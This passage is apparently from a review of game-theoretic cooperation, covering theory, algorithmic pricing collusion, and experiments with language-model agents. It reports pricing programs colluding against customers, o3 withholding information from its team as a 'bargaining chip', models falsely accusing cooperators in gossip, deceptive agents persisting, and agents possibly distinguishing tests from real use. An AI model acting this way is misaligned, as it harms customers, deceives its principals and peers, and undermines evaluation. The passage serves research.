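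| Last round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.85 |
| Only the other player defected | 0.37 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 0.51 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever the opponent does, the extortioner's average gain above 25 points per round is exactly twice the opponent's. The opponent earns the most by always cooperating, which gives it 33.6 points per round and the extortioner 42.3.

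Extortion works against an opponent who adapts to the extortioner, but it does poorly in an evolving population. Two extortioners end up defecting against each other and earn 25 each. An extortioner and a tit-for-tat player also earn 25 each, whereas two tit-for-tat players earn 40 each, so a few extortioners can't invade a tit-for-tat population. An unconditional cooperator can invade a population of extortioners, because it earns 33.6 against them, more than they earn against each other. Hilbe and colleagues found in 2013 that extortionate strategies can help cooperation get started but are never a stable outcome of evolution.

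### Opposite verdicts from similar models

When populations keep moving between equilibria, researchers can compare how much time they spend at each. An outcome is stochastically stable if a population still spends a substantial share of its time there as random changes of strategy become extremely rare. Cooperation is stochastically stable in some models but not in others.

Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, modelled strategies as machines with a limited number of internal states. Machines with higher long-run average payoffs do better, and among those with equal averages, the one with fewer states does better. Always defecting needs one state, while tit-for-tat needs two. The machine that always defects is then the only evolutionarily stable one. It is also the only stochastically stable one if there is an upper limit on the number of states.

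The proof uses the fact that cooperative machines never carry out their threats against each other. For any machine with at least two states that does as well as possible against itself, there is a mutant that has the same number of states and makes the same moves but ignores what its opponent does. Selection favors neither machine, so the mutant can spread. Always defecting is simpler than the mutant's strategy and is a best reply to it, because the mutant doesn't respond to its opponent's moves.

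*In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) reduces a strategy's payoff slightly for each state it has, instead of using complexity only to break ties. In its model with discounting, constant defection is again the only evolutionarily stable strategy. Weaker forms of stability allow some cooperation, but only after an opening defection, which makes players use the state they need for punishment. Yet when the payoff reduction was very small, simulated populations still moved between different levels of cooperation, so evolutionary stability did not predict where they would stay.

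Cooperation does better in *Evolution and information in a gift-giving game* (Johnson, Levine and Pesendorfer, 2001), where players meet at random and can look up how their partners behaved in the past. In the stochastically stable outcome, nobody gives gifts if a gift's value to the recipient is less than twice its cost to the giver, and players exchange gifts if the value is more than four times the cost. A single way of recording past behaviour supports the exchange. Cooperation therefore needs a larger benefit to be stochastically stable than to be an equilibrium.

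Both models involve random change and repeated interaction, but they differ in what players know about each other and in whether complexity counts against a strategy. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared such theories with their experimental results. The students' behaviour contradicted both theories in which very patient players always end up defecting and theories in which they always end up cooperating. It supported theories that predict cooperation only when conditions are favourable enough.

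### Learners that follow their own payoffs

In a single-play prisoner's dilemma with R = 40, defecting earns 10 to 13 points more than cooperating, depending on how likely the other player is to cooperate. A gradient learner therefore keeps lowering its probability of cooperating until it reaches zero, whatever the other player does. Cooperating would give the other player 25 to 28 points more, but the learner's own payoff doesn't include this gain. Two such learners both end up defecting, unless changing one player's parameter also changes the other's behaviour strongly enough.

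Learning to cooperate can increase an agent's payoff when it chooses between repeated-game strategies. But a learner choosing between the grim trigger and constant defection moves towards the grim trigger only if enough other agents already use it.

Some less exact ways of learning are more favourable to cooperation. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, considered players who imagine trying each move once and choose whichever turns out better. They changed the usual stag hunt so that when one player cooperates and the other defects, the defector gets the lower payoff. A player who expects cooperation with probability x then cooperates with probability 2x − x², which is higher than x unless x is 0 or 1. Cooperation therefore grows from any positive starting point, while players who maximise expected payoffs may keep defecting. In their evolutionary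 model, a population of the less exact players also resists invasion by payoff maximisers, but this depends on the altered payoffs.

### Learning what the other player will do

A more sophisticated learner tries to work out the opponent's whole strategy. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start by assigning probabilities to their opponents' possible strategies, update them by Bayes' rule after every round, and always play a best reply to their current beliefs. Players must also assign some probability to anything that can actually happen in the game, a condition often called a grain of truth.

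Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players eventually predict future play almost perfectly and come close to playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium. Suppose R = 40 and δ = 3/4, and each player believes the other uses either the grim trigger or constant defection. If both consider the grim trigger at least 30 percent likely, cooperating is worth the risk, so both cooperate, become more confident after the first round, and cooperate forever. If both consider the grim trigger only 20 percent likely, both defect, which confirms their pessimism. In both cases they have learned correctly and reached an equilibrium.

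In 1997, John Nachbar showed that the grain-of-truth condition can be hard to satisfy. It requires players' beliefs to allow for what their opponents will actually do. But an opponent who is also learning and making best replies may act in ways those beliefs exclude, and expanding the beliefs to include more strategies can make the best replies more complicated too.

The problem is easiest to see in matching pennies, where two players each show a coin, one winning if the coins match and the other if they differ. If neither randomises, they can't both predict the other's next move correctly and play to win, because the coins would have to both match and differ. Nachbar's result concerns players who must learn and make best replies after every possible history. In 2022, Thomas Norman showed that they often need to do so only after histories that actually occur, but that this isn't enough in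 some games, which include ones like matching pennies but not the prisoner's dilemma.

### Do language models learn in this way?

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extended these results to agents that don't always make the best reply to their beliefs. Language models answer partly at random, so Kang assumes that an agent picks one hypothesis about its opponent, with a probability equal to its belief in it, and makes a best reply to that hypothesis. If the agent gives 90 percent probability to one strategy and 10 percent to another, two independent picks would differ 18 percent of the time. The agent then loses at most 18 percent of the range of possible payoffs compared with a best reply to its full beliefs. The loss disappears as the agent becomes certain.

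Kang assumes that the agents see each other's moves without error and that the game isn't one of Norman's problem cases. Each agent also has a finite list of strategies its opponent might be using, which includes the true one. During play, each agent must eventually rule out every other strategy on its list that would change its own best plan. Then, for any margin of error ε, the agents' future play eventually comes within ε of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than ε by changing strategy, and stays there. The theorem requires no extra training, but it doesn't limit how long convergence can take.

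The assumption about the list is demanding. Kang points out that even a learning opponent formally has one fixed strategy, the complete rule by which it learns and chooses. But that rule, or one that leads to the same decisions, has to be on the list, so Nachbar's difficulty remains.

If agents learn to predict each other's next move but look only one round ahead, making the best immediate reply, they eventually play an equilibrium of the stage game. In the prisoner's dilemma that equilibrium is mutual defection, because defecting is the best immediate reply even when an agent correctly predicts that the other will cooperate.

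Kang tested these predictions with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, playing against a copy of itself. The five games were:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 0 and −5;
- a game in which players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes;
- a game in which two firms can take turns running promotions;
- a game in which a helper assists someone who may work or shirk;
- a game in which a buyer must trust a seller to provide good quality.

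Each condition had 20 matches of at least 200 rounds, with a 75 percent chance of another round after that. In the first condition, the model chose a move directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it first predicted the opponent's next move. In the third, it inferred which strategy on a list the opponent was using, and a program then simulated possible replies and picked the best plan.

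In rounds 190 to 200, all versions made moves consistent with some equilibrium, except the direct version in the buyer and seller game. This measure counts mutual defection as a success, so Kang also measured how often the players followed a particular cooperative plan. The instructions described the plan and told the model to expect that its opponent would probably follow it. When payoffs were known, the two simpler versions never followed the plan in those rounds in any game. The table shows how often the planning version did, and how often the better of the simpler versions did when players had to learn their payoffs from noisy experience.

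| Game | Planning, known payoffs | Planning, unknown payoffs | Better simpler version, unknown payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 99.5% | 72.7% | 15.0% |
| Coordination | 100% | 78.6% | 0% |
| Promotions | 100% | 75.9% | 3.6% |
| Helper | 99.5% | 79.1% | 5.0% |
| Buyer and seller | 100% | 75.0% | 10.0% |

All versions had the same instructions, so the large difference came from looking further ahead. But the experiment tested whether agents can carry out a cooperative plan that they expect others to follow, and Kang describes it in similar terms. It didn't test whether they would find such a plan or choose it over an uncooperative equilibrium. The model also played against a copy of itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents from different developers, although the theorem covers them.

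### Pricing programs that learn to collude

Cooperation between players can harm others. If competing sellers all keep their prices high, they earn more at their customers' expense. Researchers call it algorithmic collusion when independent pricing programs learn to keep prices above the competitive level. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) traces the idea to around 2015.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs were not told to collude and could not communicate, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers made one program undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and both then returned to high prices. This pattern looked like the reward and punishment of a repeated-game equilibrium.

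There is also evidence from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a study of German petrol stations, in which margins rose in local two-firm markets after both firms adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), the margins rose gradually, which suggests that the programs were learning. It is hard to tell from such data whether fear of punishment kept prices high.

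Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the simulations of Calvano and colleagues and found the same high prices and the same reaction to undercutting. They then switched off learning and tested the trained programs. The programs' reactions deterred only price cuts that no profit-maximising rival would choose, so the return to high prices after undercutting was not good evidence of a punishment strategy. The high prices survived because neither program tried the price cuts that would have been profitable.

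A prisoner's dilemma with R = 40 shows how this can happen. Suppose two learners remember only what each move earned the last time they tried it. Both have been defecting and getting 25. If both try cooperating in the same round, each gets 40 and now prefers cooperation. They keep cooperating until one tries defecting again and gets 50. The less they experiment, the longer they cooperate, though mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium here. Several studies reviewed in *Who Leads and Who Collects* likewise attribute seemingly collusive prices to insufficient experimentation or to the learning rule itself.

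The two learners also need to try cooperating at the same time, because one that cooperates alone gets 12 and goes back to defecting. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), programs that don't condition on past prices settle on high prices less easily when they update at different times. The paper suggests that random update times could reduce collusion, and that fears of collusion may be exaggerated where programs can't easily see and react to a competitor's current price. Most studies also involve only two sellers, and both theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion is harder with more sellers.

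But some programs do learn collusion that is an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues found that their programs learned slowly, and speculated that more advanced ones might be faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* confirms this for one class of algorithms. In some runs, these algorithms quickly learned collusive strategies that were best replies to each other, so neither seller could gain by undercutting. They couldn't learn this while their rival was setting prices at random, because a rival that ignores past prices never punishes a price cut.

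## Where do AI agents cooperate and where do they stop?

Unlike pricing programs, which learn a single task, a language model can play any game that researchers describe to it in words. Researchers can therefore test the same agent under many conditions and see when it stops cooperating. The table presents the conditions for cooperation in a social dilemma as questions about an AI agent.

| Condition | Question about the agent | What theory predicts |
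|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Will this agent, or a successor that inherits its record, meet the others again? Does anyone know which meeting is the last? | Agents defect if δ is below g/(1 + g) or they know the last round. Otherwise cooperation is possible, but constant defection is still an equilibrium. |
| Memory | How many past rounds can it consult? | Without memory, it can't reward or punish. Extra memory does no harm, because agents can ignore old rounds. |
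| Identifiability | Can others recognise it? Can it return under a new name? | In a large anonymous population with a few committed defectors, almost nobody cooperates. A record that follows each agent can restore cooperation. |
| Observability | How accurately do others learn what it did, or what its code will do? | The less a defection changes what others see, the more patience cooperation requires. Agents that read each other's code can cooperate in a single play. |
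| Known payoffs | Do the agents know what each outcome is worth to the others? | If they can hide this, no bargaining procedure secures every worthwhile deal. Multiplying all payoffs by the same number changes nothing. |
| Similarity | How likely is a copy to cooperate if this agent cooperates, and if it defects? | Evidential reasoners cooperate if the match is close enough. Causal reasoners defect however close it is. |

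The people who deploy AI agents can choose many of these conditions. An agent may run for only one task, or it may keep the same account and a full log of its past for years. Many agents may also be copies of one model.

Most of the experiments below used models from 2025 or earlier, or small versions of newer ones. Stronger models have since appeared, so the results are better evidence about which conditions change behaviour than about how often the best current agents cooperate.

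### Where models behave as theory predicts

Recent models usually defect when a game is played only once. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models a prisoner's dilemma, a traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game, and told each model to earn as many points as it could. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash defected almost every time. The oldest model, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode in about 80 percent of cases. Playing against copies of themselves did not make the newer models cooperate. This doesn't refute the argument from matching reasoning, which applies to players who know how alike they are.

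*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to the discount factor, δ. Nine copies of a model took turns as donor and recipient. A donor could give up 1 point so that the recipient gained 5. No pair met twice, so a recipient could never return the favour, but it could post a public message about the donor. A donor who helps gives up 1 point now and keeps a reputation that earns 5 points in the next round, so cooperation can be an equilibrium if 5δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.2. The table shows the percentage of donors who helped, averaged over five runs. Zhu and colleagues class the first four models as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

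| | No gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, δ = 0.1 | Gossip, δ = 0.5 | Gossip, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can cooperation be an equilibrium?** | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 2 | 1 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 36 | 69 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 0 | 52 | 65 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0 | 0 | 27 | 90 | 94 |
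| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 54 | 24 | 1 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 0 | 50 | 62 | 60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning and o4-mini fit the theory in all five columns. GPT-4o mini helped almost everyone when there was gossip, whatever the discount factor (δ). The prompts in the main comparison told the models about the game's equilibria, which may have helped them. Without this hint, the two best-fitting models still cooperated in every round at δ = 0.99, but Zhu and colleagues don't report results without the hint for lower values of δ.

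Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested newer models and located a switching point more precisely than three discount factors allow. An agent could earn 0.35 points on its own task, or give those up and lose another k points to investigate a danger to another agent. Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team succeeded only if the agent investigated. Success was worth 1 point, of which the agent received a share α. A purely self-interested agent should therefore investigate only if α is greater than 0.35 + k.

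For each of nine values of k, Malenfant compared this prediction with the share at which a model began to investigate more than half the time. The average difference was 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never investigated when doing so would leave it 0.05 points worse off, and always investigated when it would gain 0.05 points. But the agents' partner was scripted, so they had little reason to worry about what others would do, which is the main difficulty in most repeated games.

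### Where cooperation is possible but models don't reach it

That difficulty returns in the rest of CoopEval, where Tewolde and colleagues added mechanisms that can sustain cooperation to the same four dilemmas:

- With repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round.
- With reputation, players changed partners every round but saw their new partner's recent moves. In one version they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.
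- With mediation, players could let a mediator move for them, and knew its plan in advance.
- With contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on their moves.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts and then voted on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which better-performing models became more common.

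| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.23 | |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues were surprised by these differences, because all the mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium. The ranking makes more sense given how much a cooperator risks under each mechanism. In their prisoner's dilemma, T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0. If a contract makes any defector pay the other player 1.5 points, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. If a mediator cooperates when both players use it and otherwise defects, using it is never worse than playing alone. Repetition doesn't offer this protection, since a player who opens by cooperating may meet a defector. With reputation,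 a player also has to trust future strangers to read the record and reward it.

When reputation information was available, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record yet. They also cooperated more when δ was lower, the opposite of what theory predicts.

Changing δ from 0.7 to 0.8 or 0.9 made no difference in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. All three values are above the thresholds for equilibrium (0.5) and risk dominance (2/3), so the result contradicts neither condition. But p*, which is how confident a player must be in the other for cooperating to be worthwhile, falls from 0.43 to 0.11 over this range. The results that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled suggest that a fall of that size would raise cooperation among experienced people by about 35 percentage points.

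The figures after selection are encouraging, but only the six models competed, so no new strategies could arise. In García and van Veelen's simulations, new strategies brought down cooperative populations.

Longer memory often reduces cooperation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had seven open models play four dilemmas against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, with a 0.99 probability of continuing after each. The models could see between 0 and 80 past rounds. With no history they mostly defected, as theory predicts. In 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation stayed at 95 percent or higher as the visible history grew, but in the other 18 it declined. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see two past rounds, and in 20.6 percent when it could see 80.

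One likely reason is that models choose partly at random, and a longer record keeps each stray defection visible for more rounds. If two players each defect by accident once in a hundred moves, a two-round record will contain no accidental defections 96 percent of the time, but an 80-round record only 20 percent of the time. An agent that cooperated only when the record was clean would soon stop cooperating. People become more lenient when signals are noisy, but many of these models apparently did not.

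Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the history mattered, and not just its length, by replacing it with an equally long record of cooperation. Much of the lost cooperation returned. They also trained the small model Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about the long-run consequences of moves in the public goods game. After training, with 80 rounds visible, the model cooperated 15 to 79 percentage points more often, depending on the game, and the improvement extended to the three games it had not trained on. But 98 percent of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned both to look ahead and simply to cooperate.

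Small additions to a game can also lead models to the bad equilibrium. When Zhu and colleagues let donors post reports about themselves, cooperation at δ = 0.99 fell from 94 to 15 percent in Llama 4 Maverick and from 69 to 0 percent in Qwen3-235B. Cooperation fell even though recipients could still report what donors had done and everyone could have ignored the donors' own claims.

Models may fail to help each other even when they lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested teams made up of ten copies of the same model. The agents had tasks that required pieces of information, many of which other agents held. They could send a piece without any penalty and keep a copy, and they were told to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. Teams of OpenAI's o3 completed 17 percent as many tasks as a perfectly cooperative team, compared with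 50 percent for the weaker o3-mini and 79 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to test whether models were unwilling to cooperate or unable to. When a program answered all requests, o3 reached 95 percent of the maximum, so it could do the work. When a program made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15 percent. In its private reasoning, o3 called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

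An agent that cares only about its own revenue gains nothing directly from sending information and loses nothing, so theory allows it to either send or withhold it. Yadav and colleagues gave agents a reason to send by adding a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent. The output of o3 nearly tripled, to about half of the maximum. All eight models in the study date from 2025, so we don't know whether the strongest current models still withhold information.

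Agents that write programs could in principle avoid doubt about each other by reading each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such code. They showed the models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84 percent when every name in the code was meaningless.

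Copies of another model, Kimi-K2, then wrote programs to play ten-round games. Each program received the other's code as input, and both players could rewrite their programs after each match. The programs used each other's code most in the first match. Later programs relied more on past moves, and in the prisoner's dilemma many were simple variants of tit-for-tat. The agents mostly used ordinary reciprocity, although they could have used conditions like those of CliqueBot or FairBot.

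Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to avoid deception, some to deceive where it paid, and some only to maximise their score. When they simulated selection in the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the score maximisers displaced both, so being able to read each other's code did not guarantee that cooperative agents would win.

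### Where models cooperate although theory rules it out

GPT-4o mini helped 96 percent of the time in Zhu and colleagues' game with a known last round. Other models also cooperate when they know which round is last. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play 10,000 prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, and told them each time that the game would last ten rounds. Cooperation ranged from 27 to 91 percent, depending on the model and the size of the payoffs, although backward induction predicts constant defection.

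Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves g, ℓ and every equilibrium unchanged, so it should not have affected cooperation. The table shows each model's lowest and highest average cooperation across the ten factors.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
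| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The models responded to the scale, unlike the people in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey. Different models often moved in opposite directions, so an average over all five hides much of the effect.

Some of the cooperation may come from misreading the game. The prompts listed the payoffs as penalties. Before scaling, the penalty was 10 or 2 for cooperating and 6 or 0 for defecting, depending on the other player's move. A model that mistook these penalties for points would cooperate for selfish reasons, because cooperating would appear to score higher. This would explain why, at the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. For Qwen3, the difference was 91 percentage points at those scales and 68 at the larger ones. The Arabic and Chinese prompts made the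 mistake easier to make, since they listed penalties but asked the model to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues leave the cause open and note that their checks don't show whether the models understood the dilemma.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) offers weaker evidence from a small study of five small, older models. In an earlier experiment, people cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with fixed partners and 28.5 percent of the time with changing ones. One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, cooperated in every round in both conditions.

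Malenfant found that two newer models investigated even when this reduced their own payoff. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3 percent of such cases and Fable 5 in 97.9 percent. Misunderstanding can't explain this, because both models always answered correctly when asked which choice had the higher payoff. In some of their explanations, they acknowledged the loss but gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

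Such an agent may have different payoffs from the ones in the instructions. Suppose that, in the running example with R = 40, an agent values each point the other player gets as much as w points of its own. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers its own score by 10 points and raises the other player's by 28 if the other player cooperates, or lowers its own by 13 and raises the other's by 25 if the other player defects. If w is above 13/25 = 0.52, cooperation is the dominant move and the agent no longer faces a dilemma.

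But no single value of w describes Fable 5. In a fuller version of Malenfant's game, two copies of a model had to investigate for each other, exchange warnings and act on them. Fable 5 investigated 56 percent of the time when doing so did not reduce its payoff and 6 percent of the time when it reduced its payoff by 0.15, and its teams never succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol had closely followed its own interest with a scripted partner, but here it investigated 70 percent of the time even when doing so reduced its payoff by 0.30. Malenfant calculates that for agents who count only their own payoffs, mutual investigation stops being an equilibrium when the reduction exceeds 0.15.

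### How much depends on the wording?

How often models cooperate can also depend on the format of the prompt. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told models to act as a strategic player who wants to maximise their payoff, and presented this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table with the same meaning. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. With 30 runs per condition, this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Changing the format shifted cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2.

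Moral language in the instructions also increased cooperation, but how the prompt presented past moves made little difference. A researcher could not have predicted which details would matter, or in which models. So a cooperation rate measured with one prompt is poor evidence of how the same model will behave in another company's software.

The objection is weaker against comparisons that keep the wording fixed and change a single number. A change of format can't explain why DeepSeek-V3.1 helped 0, 80 and 100 percent of the time as the discount factor rose. An accident of wording is also unlikely to explain why Malenfant's results closely matched a formula at nine different costs. But a new wording could still move the switching points or remove them. Han and colleagues found that even the effect of payoff size depended on the language of the prompt. Within each model, the effect was roughly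 twice as large in the most sensitive language as in the least sensitive one. Ye and colleagues recommend testing each claim with several equivalent wordings and several models, and limiting it to the conditions where it holds.

A model's average cooperation rate can be close to the human one even when its agents behave differently from individual people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat a large human experiment in which each player played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Of nine open models, they chose Llama 4 for closer study because its average was nearest to the human one. On a regular grid of 625 players, people cooperated 37 percent of the time and Llama 4 agents 29 percent. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off in both groups. But individual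 cooperation rates varied much less among the agents, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points compared with 17 among people. The agents also responded differently from people to their neighbours' previous moves. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some results closer to the human ones, but did not make the remaining agents respond to their neighbours as people did.

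### What a model of AI agents would have to measure

Two populations with the same cooperation rate can respond quite differently when δ, the payoffs or their partners change. To predict those responses, we would need to know the quantities in the formulas.

The first is what the agents value. The points in the instructions are only a guess at this, as Fable 5 shows. Researchers can estimate the weight w an agent puts on other agents' payoffs by varying how many points it gives up to help and finding where it stops helping. They should then repeat the test with all payoffs multiplied by a constant. If the stopping point moves relative to the other payoffs, as Han and colleagues' results suggest it might, no fixed set of payoffs describes the agent.

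Patience needs the same treatment, because the δ an agent acts on may differ from the one in its prompt. CoopEval's three values for repetition were all above both the equilibrium and risk dominance thresholds, so a test should use values on both sides of each threshold. Researchers also need to know how confident an agent is that others will cooperate, because p* can predict behaviour only when compared with that belief.

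An agent's response to each recent history is more informative than its average cooperation rate. The rule that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder used for people depends only on the last round. A rule for a language model would also need the length of the visible record and a rate of random slips, because slips do more damage when agents remember them longer or the group is larger.

Cooperation in groups that rely on gossip or logs depends on how accurate the reports are and on what share of agents always defect. Some models in Zhu and colleagues' experiments praised defectors or accused cooperators of defecting. Sugaya and Wolitzky's measure of detectability is 7.1 for reports that are right 90 percent of the time and 0.17 for reports that are right 60 percent of the time.

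It is easy to overestimate how similarly two copies of a model will act. When Ye and colleagues had GPT-5.2 play against a program that always cooperates, it defected almost every time when the game was presented as a table and cooperated almost every time when it was presented as a paragraph. It earned 2.00 points more per round with the table, the largest difference possible, since defecting on a cooperator earned 5 points and cooperating earned 3. Two copies whose instructions differ only in format could therefore be poor evidence about each other's choices, even though they share every parameter. Researchers would have to estimate the chance that the copies' choices match separately for each move, using the prompts the agents will receive in use. Such tests also reveal little about an agent that can tell a test from real use.
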